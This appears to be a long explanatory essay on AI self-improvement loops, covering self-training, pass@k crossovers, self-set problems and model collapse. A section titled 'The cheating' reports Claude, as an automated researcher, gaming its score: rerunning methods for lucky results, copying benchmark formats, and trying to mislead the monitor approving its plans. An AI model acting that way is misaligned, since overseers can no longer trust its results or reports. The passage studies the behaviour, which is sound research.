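For example, a template for reducing sycophancy could pair a simple factual question with a user's confident but wrong opinion. The correct answer politely sticks to the facts. Opus 4.8 can already answer the question, so to write a useful example, Sonnet 5 only has to identify which behaviour needs practice and doesn't need more knowledge than Opus. This helps explain how a weaker model could improve a stronger one, which is difficult if the stronger model learns only by copying the weaker model's solutions.

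Sonnet 5's data was also checked differently. Rejection sampling checks each solution before training, but Sonnet 5 got one score for a whole dataset, and only after a model had been trained on it and tested. It received a score about every 70 minutes, while DeepSeek graded millions of attempts in training R1-Zero.

Sonnet 5 probably changed mostly which existing abilities Opus used, because 2,400 examples can teach a model to admit uncertainty more often but are unlikely to teach it much new mathematics. The experiment measured capability only to check that it didn't fall, so it gives no evidence that a model can design data that makes its successor more capable. The researchers also did not use the improved Opus to train another model, and a gain ratio can't be calculated from one round.

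o3's curriculum may have combined both kinds of help. Bubeck's emphasis on "the right kind of data" is about design, but o3 also seems to have written the material itself. If so, any error in o3's understanding could have entered GPT-5's training, which is less of a risk when the answers come from somewhere else.

### The cheating

Claude sometimes tried to raise its score without improving the method. A monitoring system searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including Claude's written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases Claude resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10 it made training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these.

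Resubmitting a method is the mildest of the three but the only one that worked. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten runs will be about 4.6 points above the true score on average, even though the method hasn't improved. None of the methods that the paper reports as its best came from a cheating attempt.

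The other two kinds are more worrying for a process with less supervision. In one case, Claude planned to describe some benchmark-like data as "genuinely generic" so that the monitor would accept it. The researchers caught this because Claude wrote down its intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not be true of future models. The 2.4% is the share the monitor found, so the real figure could be higher.

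### What people still decided

People chose the ten failures, picked and validated the benchmarks, set the rules and supplied the models and computers. As Digital Trends notes, they also decided whether the results were good enough. Claude did the searching, and the 30 runs that started from a human expert's idea did about as well as the 30 in which Claude chose its own direction. Running one automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

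Anthropic says it might want to go further and have Claude align its stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in March 2026 that the company was extending reinforcement learning beyond easily verified fields and towards longer tasks, according to a profile published with the launch transcript.

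Longer tasks slow down each round of improvement. Claude could try hundreds of ideas because each one needed only half an hour of training and a fixed set of tests. Some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, and finding them reliably could take many such runs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

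## Does self-training add ability? A loop with no teacher

DeepSeek and OpenAI have shown that one model's output can help train another, but their results don't show whether this training adds ability or makes existing ability more dependable. Strozzi built a small experiment to distinguish the two. A model with 4 billion parameters writes short programs, an exact interpreter checks them, and the model trains on the ones that work. No stronger model takes part, so any new ability has to come from the loop.

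### Finding a program from two examples

In each task, the model gets a few inputs with their outputs and must write a program that turns each input into its output, much as a spreadsheet can fill in a column from its first few entries. If the examples are "Zoe Lee" → "L" and "Al Roy" → "R", the obvious program takes the first letter of the surname. But a program that takes the third character from the end also fits both examples, and it would turn "Ann Smith" into "i" instead of "S".

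Strozzi calls this a "trapdoor" domain because tasks are easy to make and hard to solve. A computer picks a random program and runs it on made-up names, dates, email addresses and codes until it has twelve examples. The model sees two of them and writes a program, which counts as correct only if it also works on examples the model hasn't seen. Luck plays little part, since a different program picked at random fitted a task's visible examples in only 5 of 1,000 trials.

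The loop is a version of STaR without hints. In each round, the model writes programs for new tasks, the interpreter tests them on the hidden examples, and the next version trains only on that round's working programs. Strozzi ran two rounds, producing v1 and v2. The base model, v0, is a Qwen model that Strozzi had already fine-tuned on programs with up to three parts. Strozzi measured progress on two fixed banks of 200 tasks, an easy one with programs of up to three parts and a hard one with programs of up to four.

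Strozzi also trained a critic to choose among programs that fit the visible examples. The critic raised the share of tasks with a correct final choice by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The correct program was already among the candidates, so this gain required no new ability in the model that wrote them. The critic had no part in the training loop.

### Gains over two rounds

The main score is pass@8, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in eight attempts. Strozzi first measured one training run, averaging over six splits of the examples into visible and hidden sets, then compared four runs with different random seeds on a single split.

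| Change in pass@8, in points | Easy bank, round 1 | Easy bank, round 2 | Hard bank, round 1 | Hard bank, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | +6.4 | +2.3 | +3.2 | +3.9 |
| Average of four runs | +7.2 | +1.9 | +5.1 | +2.8 |

In the first run, the gain on the hard bank grew slightly, which on its own would look like compounding. But the average gain over four runs shrank on both banks. Strozzi reports that every run slowed down, though the first run's counts don't fit that as well. On the division of examples Strozzi used to compare the four runs, the first run solved 76 hard tasks, then 84, then 92, a gain of eight each time. It is safer to conclude that the gains shrink on average than that they always shrink, and two rounds are very few for judging a trend.

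### More attempts favour the base model

The other test for compounding is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts. Strozzi gave both models 64 attempts at each task.

| Model | Easy bank, 8 attempts | Easy bank, 64 attempts | Hard bank, 8 attempts | Hard bank, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (v0) | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
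| After two rounds (v2) | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model solves more tasks than the base model with eight attempts, but fewer with 64. At 64 attempts, the base model led in all four runs, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. The runs all used the same tasks and the same measurement of the base model, so they are not four independent confirmations. Still, nothing here suggests that training extended the range of tasks the model can solve, and Strozzi concludes that the loop amplifies but does not compound.

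Training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt and still leave it solving fewer problems when it gets 64 attempts at each. In an invented example, a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 3% before training. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to 0.1%.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 3% | 4% | 28% | 91% |
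| After training | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 50% | 53% |

With one or eight attempts, the gain on A outweighs the loss on B. With 64, the loss on B is larger, because the old model would almost certainly have solved A anyway. This split can arise by chance. In a round with eight attempts per problem, A has a 34% chance of yielding a correct trace and B has a 22% chance. If only A does, training reinforces whatever worked on A, and if B needs a different approach, the model will try that approach less often from then on.

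Strozzi acknowledges that the study covers only one small model, one artificial programming language and two rounds. The exact interpreter may also partly explain the result, since it rewards only correct programs that the model already finds, and nothing in the loop pushes the model to explore.

### Reinforcement learning with many attempts

Strozzi took the test from a larger study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared public base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The main comparison used three Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds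 of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed both scores on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 on new problems | pass@256 on new problems |
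|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell only slightly. The last 300 steps added three points to pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by more than four, so stopping early would have avoided most of the loss. On the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model given many attempts solved 19 of the 30 problems. Its base model solved those 19 and four others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not.

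Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's traces beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This fits what DeepSeek found with its smaller models.

In Go, reinforcement learning took a program far beyond its starting point. Yue and colleagues suggest that a language model stays closer to where it started. It has vastly more possible continuations than a Go program, so it relies on its base model's tendencies to earn any reward, and those tendencies also limit what it tries.

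### Right answers by luck

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. If base models guess more than trained ones do, the crossover might reflect luck instead of reasoning.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful traces for the problems that each model solved least often. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Neither model seems to have reached correct answers by luck much more often than the other, though the AIME numbers are tiny.

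Reading traces by hand isn't foolproof either. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper presents as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The method is sound, but a strict checker would reject the trace for its arithmetic.

Some researchers, including Wen and colleagues in 2026, attribute the crossover to the choice of metric. Requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer would lower both models' scores, but it would remove the crossover only if the base model's score fell more, and the hand checks give little sign of that. The programming results also suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

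### ProRL and longer training

The main evidence that self-training does add ability comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model for much longer. They reported that pass@k rose for every k they tried, and that the trained model solved problems its base model had failed on every attempt it was given. Some of these were graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in training.

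Strozzi points to several differences in the training. Strozzi's loop ran for two rounds and taught the model to imitate correct programs, while ProRL used reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks. ProRL also limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer version, so that the model could keep changing but remain stable. The base model matters too. ProRL began with the smallest of the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's traces, so some of what the long training brought out may have come from that teacher.

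Strozzi also doubts that a score of zero means a model lacks an ability. In the string tasks, the model at first scored zero on some types of program, but each of these types had at most five test tasks. With larger samples, it scored between 5% and 38% on the same types. To show that a model has learned to solve something new, researchers first have to show that it couldn't solve it before.

### Which crossovers are real

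*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, September 2026) re-examined many of these comparisons with better statistics. Yang notes that scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires evidence, on the same problems, that the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one.

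Few of the published crossovers meet the standard. Yang tested nine public models at the usual answer-length limits, and only one met it, narrowly and before any correction for running several tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as leading examples. All four appear to cross, but in three the crossing could be due to chance.

The result depended heavily on the length limit. An attempt that hits the limit scores zero, and base models tend to write longer responses. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version, and never caught up. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the base model did catch up, and the crossing passed Yang's test.

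Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, using the longer limit and 1,060 competition problems that appeared in none of the other sets. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters started ahead of their base models but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. One of them was ProRL's, which led its base model by 11 points with one attempt and trailed it by 2 points with 128. Of two models with 7 billion parameters, one stayed ahead of its base model throughout and the other finished level. So crossovers do happen, but not to every model, and they can be small.

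Given 128 attempts at each problem, ProRL's trained model solved about 11 problems that its base model had missed, and missed 33 that its base model had solved. Training can also have very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

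On most of the 33 lost problems, more than half of the model's attempts ended in the same wrong answer. Yang gave the model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine of these problems, and it still reached the right answer only 17% of the time. Without the 33 lost problems, the crossover disappears.

These results weaken ProRL's claim that longer training raises pass@k everywhere, but they don't rule out that its model learned something new. Yang tested the model on competition mathematics, whereas the graph-colouring result concerned a different kind of problem. The 11 newly solved problems may also include real gains.

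Yang also trained several copies of one small model and gave each up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems. The four copies trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind, or about half a percentage point, although one of them had gained 23 percentage points over the base model at a single attempt. A fifth copy, trained to imitate outside solutions, finished 24 problems ahead of the base model. This is another sign that outside solutions can help a model solve more problems when training on its own attempts does not.

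### Gains that a falling score can hide

A model can learn to solve new problems and still have a lower pass@256 if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that standard reinforcement learning keeps training the model on problems it has already solved, which narrows its range of approaches whether or not it is also learning something new. The paper finds that some problems the base model had failed to solve become solvable during training. With training limited to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

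Eight failed attempts are too few to show that the model could not solve a problem. The rise in pass@256 is better evidence, and it suggests that some of the narrowing comes from the choice of training problems, which a laboratory can change.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a crossover in the opposite direction for agents, which are models that act in several steps and see the results. In one category of task, the trained agent was slightly behind its base model with one attempt and 4 points ahead with 64. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of multi-step interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. The 4-point lead is weak support for that idea, because in another category the same paper treats differences of up to 5 points as showing no consistent order.

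Small samples weaken the evidence on both sides. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that training found essentially no new solutions. On a 30-problem test, those pass@64 scores would mean 20 problems solved before training and 19 after, so the drop may come from a single problem.

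### Whether amplification can add up

Amplifying existing abilities might be enough for recursive self-improvement. Gwern's argument requires only that each successor search from a better position than its predecessor, not that it gain entirely new abilities.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, which is far more attempts than any of these experiments allowed. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 80% per step, the successor solves the problem about once in nine attempts, and its solutions can train the next model. This would look like a new ability at any k researchers normally test, even though training had only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

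Training also has plenty of existing ability left to amplify. After 450 steps of training, Yue and colleagues' model solved 28% of new problems on the first attempt, while its base model had solved 69% within 256 attempts. All six training algorithms they compared left a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

*KARL* (2026) trains agents for knowledge tasks. After three rounds of training, its agent scored higher with the better of two attempts than the base model did with the best of sixteen. The paper presents this as more than sharpening, partly because the agent also solved some questions that its developers had excluded from training as unsolved. But amplification alone can produce a higher score in fewer attempts. In the invented example above, the trained model has an 84% chance of solving problem A in two attempts, while the old model has a 56% chance in sixteen.

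The crossover is a problem for this argument because it suggests that a sharpened model gains less from further search. On Strozzi's easy bank, going from 8 attempts to 64 added 22 points for the base model and only 8.5 for v2. If the extra attempts turn up fewer new solutions after each round, the next round has less new data to train on. A laboratory could reduce this effect by adding new kinds of problems, or by collecting traces from older versions of the model as well as the latest one.

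### Puzzles harder than the training set

The ten-step example assumes that practice on short problems carries over to long ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who is lying from what they say. Every extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

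Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. Unlike Strozzi's loop, this one had no outside verifier. The model judged each of its own solutions several times and was trained to prefer solutions it had mostly accepted to ones it had mostly rejected. For comparison, they also trained the model with the true answers.

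| Training on puzzles with 2 or 3 people | Score, 2–3 people | Score, 4–5 people | Score, 6–8 people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own judgement | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two rounds, own judgement | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three rounds, own judgement | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
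| One round of each, true answers second | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

Practice on small puzzles helped with larger ones. The score on puzzles with six to eight people nearly doubled, but almost all of the gain came in the first two rounds, and the model still failed four in five. The third round may not have helped at all. Qi and colleagues tried four settings for how sure the model had to be of its judgements. The table shows the best setting, and the other three ended below the best result from round two.

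Qi and colleagues also found that pass@1 rose while pass@32 stayed about the same, which they interpret as a sign that the loop mainly makes the model more confident in solutions it could already find. Pass@32 isn't very informative for the smallest puzzles, though. With three people there are only eight possible answers, so random guessing would hit the right one within 32 attempts 99% of the time.

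They attribute much of the remaining gap to mistakes in the model's own judgement. Results from a larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, suggest that this is only part of the problem. When the model revised its solutions in response to its own criticism and trained on the improvements, its overall score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached by training on true answers. But on puzzles with six to eight people, its score rose from 24.4% to 27.5% with its own judgement and to 27.0% with the true answers, so perfect checking of the small puzzles gave no extra improvement on the large ones.

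## Models that set their own problems and grade their own answers

The loops described so far all took their problems from outside the model, and nearly all used an outside verifier. Such a loop stops helping once the model has learned what it can from the available problems. Adding more is expensive, because only experts can write problems that still challenge a strong model. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add that people's feedback may teach a model little once it performs as well as they do. Researchers have therefore tried having the model both set the problems and grade the answers.

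### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write programming puzzles and then solve them, and Python checked the answers. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds three, the input is 5 and the output is 13. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 13, or work out the program from examples of inputs and outputs. For the first two kinds of puzzle, the model writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output, so the model can set puzzles that it can't solve.

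To judge how useful a puzzle is, the model attempts it several times. If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, the model's reward for proposing the puzzle is

r_propose = 1 − r̄, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

Zhao and colleagues say this favours puzzles of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most to a puzzle that the model solves only once. With eight attempts, one success earns 0.875 and four successes earn 0.5. Chance moves the target back towards the middle, because a very hard puzzle usually gets no successes and earns nothing. If the true success rate is p, the expected reward over eight attempts is

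(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

which is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%. A puzzle with a 1% success rate earns only 0.07 on average. With 64 attempts the best success rate would fall to about 6%, so a laboratory can make the puzzles harder by spending more on each one.

Training on these puzzles raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 5.7 points, a 7-billion-parameter one by 10.2 and a 14-billion-parameter one by 13.2. Two 7-billion-parameter models also gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems gained an average of 0.65. This is better evidence of transfer than most of the earlier cases provide, though programs can check answers in both subjects. Larger models gained more, but this is a comparison between different models, so it doesn't show that gains grow from round to round.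 Average scores also don't show whether training added new abilities or amplified existing ones.

The "zero" in the name means that no outside problems or solutions were added during this training. The Qwen models had already learned from a great deal of human text, and people designed the three kinds of puzzle. Python can produce any number of correct answers, but it can't measure whether a puzzle is worth solving. For example, a program that scrambles a number fifty times makes a hard puzzle, but learning to work out its output without running it may not help the model with anything else.

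### R-Zero

Later in 2025, Huang and colleagues removed the outside checker as well. Their method, R-Zero, starts with two copies of one base model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each of them several times. No program computes the right answer, so the Solver's most common answer becomes the label. If a share p̂ of the Solver's attempts agree with that answer, the Challenger's reward is

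1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

less a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and falls to 0 when they all do. The Solver then trains on the new problems, after a filter has removed those on which its attempts agreed too much or too little, and the two copies begin another round.

| Qwen3-4B base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on mathematics benchmarks | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% |

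The first round accounted for 5.5 of the 6.5 points. Huang and colleagues estimated that the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over the same three rounds.

The decline happens because the Challenger gets the highest reward for problems that split the Solver's votes, and a split vote is the least reliable guide to the right answer. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to write harder problems to split its votes, so more of the labels are wrong. Absolute Zero avoids this conflict because Python computes the answer, regardless of how well the model does on the puzzle.

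### When the majority is the answer key

Shafayat and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of voting by keeping human-written problems and removing only the answers. Their model answered each problem many times, and reinforcement learning rewarded every attempt that matched the most common answer. At first its accuracy rose about as much as in training with the true answers. With longer training on a harder set of problems, accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, so all its attempts agreed and received the full reward.

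Voting can mislead a model long before that. Take a problem with two possible answers, where each attempt is right with probability p. The majority of three attempts is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

which turns 60% into 64.8% and 40% into 35.2%. If each successor learned to answer as the majority of its predecessor's attempts did, the first problem would go from 60% to 65%, 72% and 80%, while the second would go from 40% to 35%, 28% and 20%. The average stays at 50% although the model becomes steadily more consistent. Voting therefore raises the overall score only if the right answer is already the most common one on more problems than not. With many possible answers it can win with well under half the votes, which helps explain the early gains in mathematics.

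Shafayat and colleagues found they could delay or prevent the collapse by stopping early, training on the easier problems, or using fixed labels from an earlier version of the model. Fixed labels remove the incentive to give every problem the same answer. But they also stop the answer key from improving with the model, so the loop is again limited to a fixed stock of material.

### The generation-verification gap

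Song and colleagues (2024) proposed the generation-verification gap as a measure of how much a model can gain from grading itself. It is the average quality of the model's solutions after the model filters them by its own judgement, minus their average quality before.

Suppose a share p of the solutions is correct, and the model accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Among accepted solutions, the share that is correct is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Subtracting p gives

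gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gap is positive only if a is larger than b. A model that accepts 80% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones is a poor judge, but if 40% of its solutions are correct, filtering raises that to 64%. If it accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, filtering leaves the mixture unchanged, and training on the result teaches the model nothing about which solutions are right. A model has to judge better than it produces in the sense that the solutions it accepts must be better on average than the solutions it writes. If they are, it can still improve even if it is a worse mathematician than its teachers.

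The gap also closes as the model learns. Suppose the model's verdict on a given solution never changes, and its successor learns to write only the kinds of solution it accepted. The successor is then right 64% of the time on those problems. The old judge accepts all of the successor's solutions, because the only mistakes left are ones it can't detect. The second round adds nothing unless the judge has improved or the problems have changed.

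Song and colleagues found roughly this in practice. When models repeatedly filtered and trained on their own work, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and their solutions became less varied. Larger models tended to have larger gaps relative to the room they had to improve. On factual questions the models had little or no gap, which makes sense because recognising a date as correct takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

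### Two cycles on open-ended research tasks

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (October 2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues tried self-grading on work that has no answer key. Each task was a small research project with code, results and a report, such as testing a trading strategy on stock prices and estimating how much money it could handle. The researchers took Qwen3.6-27B, a public model with 27 billion parameters, through two cycles.

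In each cycle, the model writes a plan that divides a task among several copies of itself, setting out each copy's role, the order of work and what each must report back. It carries out the plan, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the plan using its own comments. It then runs the best plan 18 times, judges the results in a tournament, and keeps up to 15 runs for training. The researchers delete the plan from the start of each transcript, much as STaR deleted its hints, so that the successor learns to work this way without instructions. The first cycle produced 119 training runs from eight tasks.

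The model being trained was the only grader during training. To measure the outcome, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare finished projects, three times each, and kept the results out of the training. No person graded the projects in these comparisons. GPT-5.5 had also written the tasks, so the model being trained did not set its own problems.

On three tasks left out of training, the judges preferred the first successor to the base model in 53.9% of their verdicts, and the second successor to the base model in 69.9%. They preferred the second successor to the first in 60.8%. Growing gains would be a sign of compounding, but three tasks is a small sample. The first successor did slightly worse than the base model on two of them, so its overall lead came entirely from the robotics task.

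Public benchmarks are more informative. Official programs or test suites score four of the six in the next table. AI judges score the other two, MLR-Bench and AstaBench, in which the model has to run experiments and write them up.

| Benchmark | Base model | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, data analysis | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| DSBench, prediction from data (0–1) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
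| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| MLR-Bench, machine-learning research (out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers delivered out of 60 | 31 | 36 | 50 |
| MLR-Bench, score per delivered paper | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| AstaBench, share of checklist met | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| AstaBench, reports delivered out of 120 | 60 | 69 | 91 |
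| AstaBench, share met per delivered report | 10.5% | 9.5% | 8.8% |

The clearest gains are on the two research benchmarks with AI judges, and they come from the successors finishing more often. A missing paper scores zero, so delivering 50 papers instead of 31 raised the MLR-Bench average, although the typical completed paper scored slightly lower. The extra papers may have been on harder tasks, so the lower score doesn't prove that quality fell. Learning to finish is useful, but it isn't the same as learning to do better research. On software tasks with strict tests, the successors did slightly worse than the base model.

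The paper's main claim is that the score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the baseline on the four research benchmarks. On DSBench the score itself rose by only 2%, so most of the improvement there must come from shorter outputs.

The base model could also do some of what its successors learned in training. On 11 of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had written, the first successor won 62.4% of the verdicts against the base model when neither got special instructions. When the researchers told both models to organise a team, the successor's share fell to 53.5%. This looks like amplification, in which the model comes to do unprompted what it could already do on request. But teamwork can't explain the gain on MLR-Bench, because neither the base model nor its successors handed work to another copy in any of the 180 runs.

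The change in the model's judgement is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. Its agreement with the two outside language models used as judges rose from 73% to 91% after the first cycle and 93% after the second, though it had been trained only to do the tasks. If training a model to do tasks also makes it better at judging them, the generation-verification gap can reopen between rounds. However, most of the improvement came in the first cycle, and agreement with two other language models is only a proxy for correctness.

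### Work without an answer key

One reader objected to Gwern's argument in January 2025, saying that a game of Go ends with a winner, but it's hard to tell whether longer thinking has improved a book summary. The reader argued that if another model judges the summary, the loop can't carry the system beyond what that model knows. Another reader suggested judging a summary by how well someone could reconstruct the book from it. That would be a real check, but it would reward packing in facts, and a good summary also leaves out what its audience doesn't need.

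The objection has held up fairly well. It fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that more reliable checks are associated with stronger self-improvement. They also describe a shift away from self-criticism, with almost all the new systems in their survey that revise their own output basing the criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking up a source.

Proof checkers are the strongest replacement for an answer key, but they can leave a model with too little to train on. Gwern replied to one critic that if a model finds one useful transcript in a thousand attempts, demanding a fully formal proof might leave none. He suggested letting the model reach answers any way it can at first and requiring correct methods later. If a model translates ordinary proofs into formal ones, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original, because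 the checker verifies only the formal version.

Rubrics divide a judgement into smaller questions, which makes it possible to grade work that has no single right answer. AstaBench scores a project by the share of checklist items it satisfies. This gives partial credit to work that would fail an all-or-nothing test. However, somebody has to write a checklist for each task, so a shortage of rubrics replaces the shortage of problems, and each rubric measures only what its author thought to list.

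Model graders are the easiest to extend to new fields, but they are also the most likely to give high scores for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. When the models revised their translations, most of the improvement was in fluency, style and terminology, and less was in faithfulness to the original. A grader that gives high scores for good prose could keep rewarding such revisions for many rounds.

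Better grading may not be what every loop needs most, though. When Lee and colleagues replaced only the grader with GPT-5.5 during the search for plans, the search improved less than when GPT-5.5 also wrote the plans. With the weaker model in every role, the search took longer but still found a plan that won all six outside verdicts on 11 of 12 tasks. Comparing two finished projects may be easier than working out how to do the next one better, which is the kind of gap Song and colleagues say self-improvement needs.

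### Model collapse

Even with a good judge, a loop might fail if its training data becomes narrower each time. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on text the first had written, and repeated this for several generations without filtering the text. Rare material disappeared first, and later models became repetitive and nonsensical. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of differently coloured jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

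Sampling error alone can cause this. If an expression appears in one in a million sentences and a model writes a million sentences for its successor, the expression has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, a successor trained only on those sentences is unlikely to use it, so the expression is even less likely to reach the model after that.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat collapse as separate from the problem of self-grading, since it could affect even a system that understood itself perfectly. They cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that a tiny share of synthetic data can cause collapse. In that result, "collapse" means that adding more data stops improving the model, which is milder than the word suggests.

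Both experiments and theory suggest ways to prevent it. In Shumailov and colleagues' tests, keeping a tenth of the original data in each generation greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the real data and all earlier output, and added each new generation's output to them.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and sampling N items gives its estimate a random error with variance s². If each generation sees only its predecessor's output, a new error adds to the old ones every time, and after t generations the variance is t × s². If the data accumulates, the new batch is only one of t, so it moves the overall average by 1/t of its own error. The total variance is then

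s² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.65 s², however many generations follow. The cost is a training set that keeps growing.

The other remedy is filtering, which trace loops already use. It prevented collapse in Zhang's experiment with a small Qwen model. Feng and colleagues argued in 2024 that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse if it separates good samples from bad ones well enough. But a filter that removes errors doesn't necessarily preserve variety. Some base models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem, which suggests that correct solutions can become less varied too.

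### Zenil's theorem

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that collapse is inevitable for a model that increasingly teaches itself. Let P be the true distribution of data, Q_t the distribution of text that model t writes, and α_t the share of fresh outside data in the next training set. The successor then learns from

P′_t = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

The theorem assumes that α_t approaches zero, so the supply of outside information dries up. Zenil regards this as what autonomous self-improvement means.

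In one part of the argument, each round moves the model's average a fraction α_t of the way back towards the truth and adds a random error with variance s². If α_t stays at 10%, the variance of the average settles at about 5 s², and at 1% it settles at about 50 s². If α_t falls to zero, the average wanders at random. A separate theorem covers training with no outside data, in which each model copies a finite sample of its predecessor's output and variety falls until little remains. Zenil adds that such a loop can't gain information about P, because all the successor's information about the world comes through the model before it.

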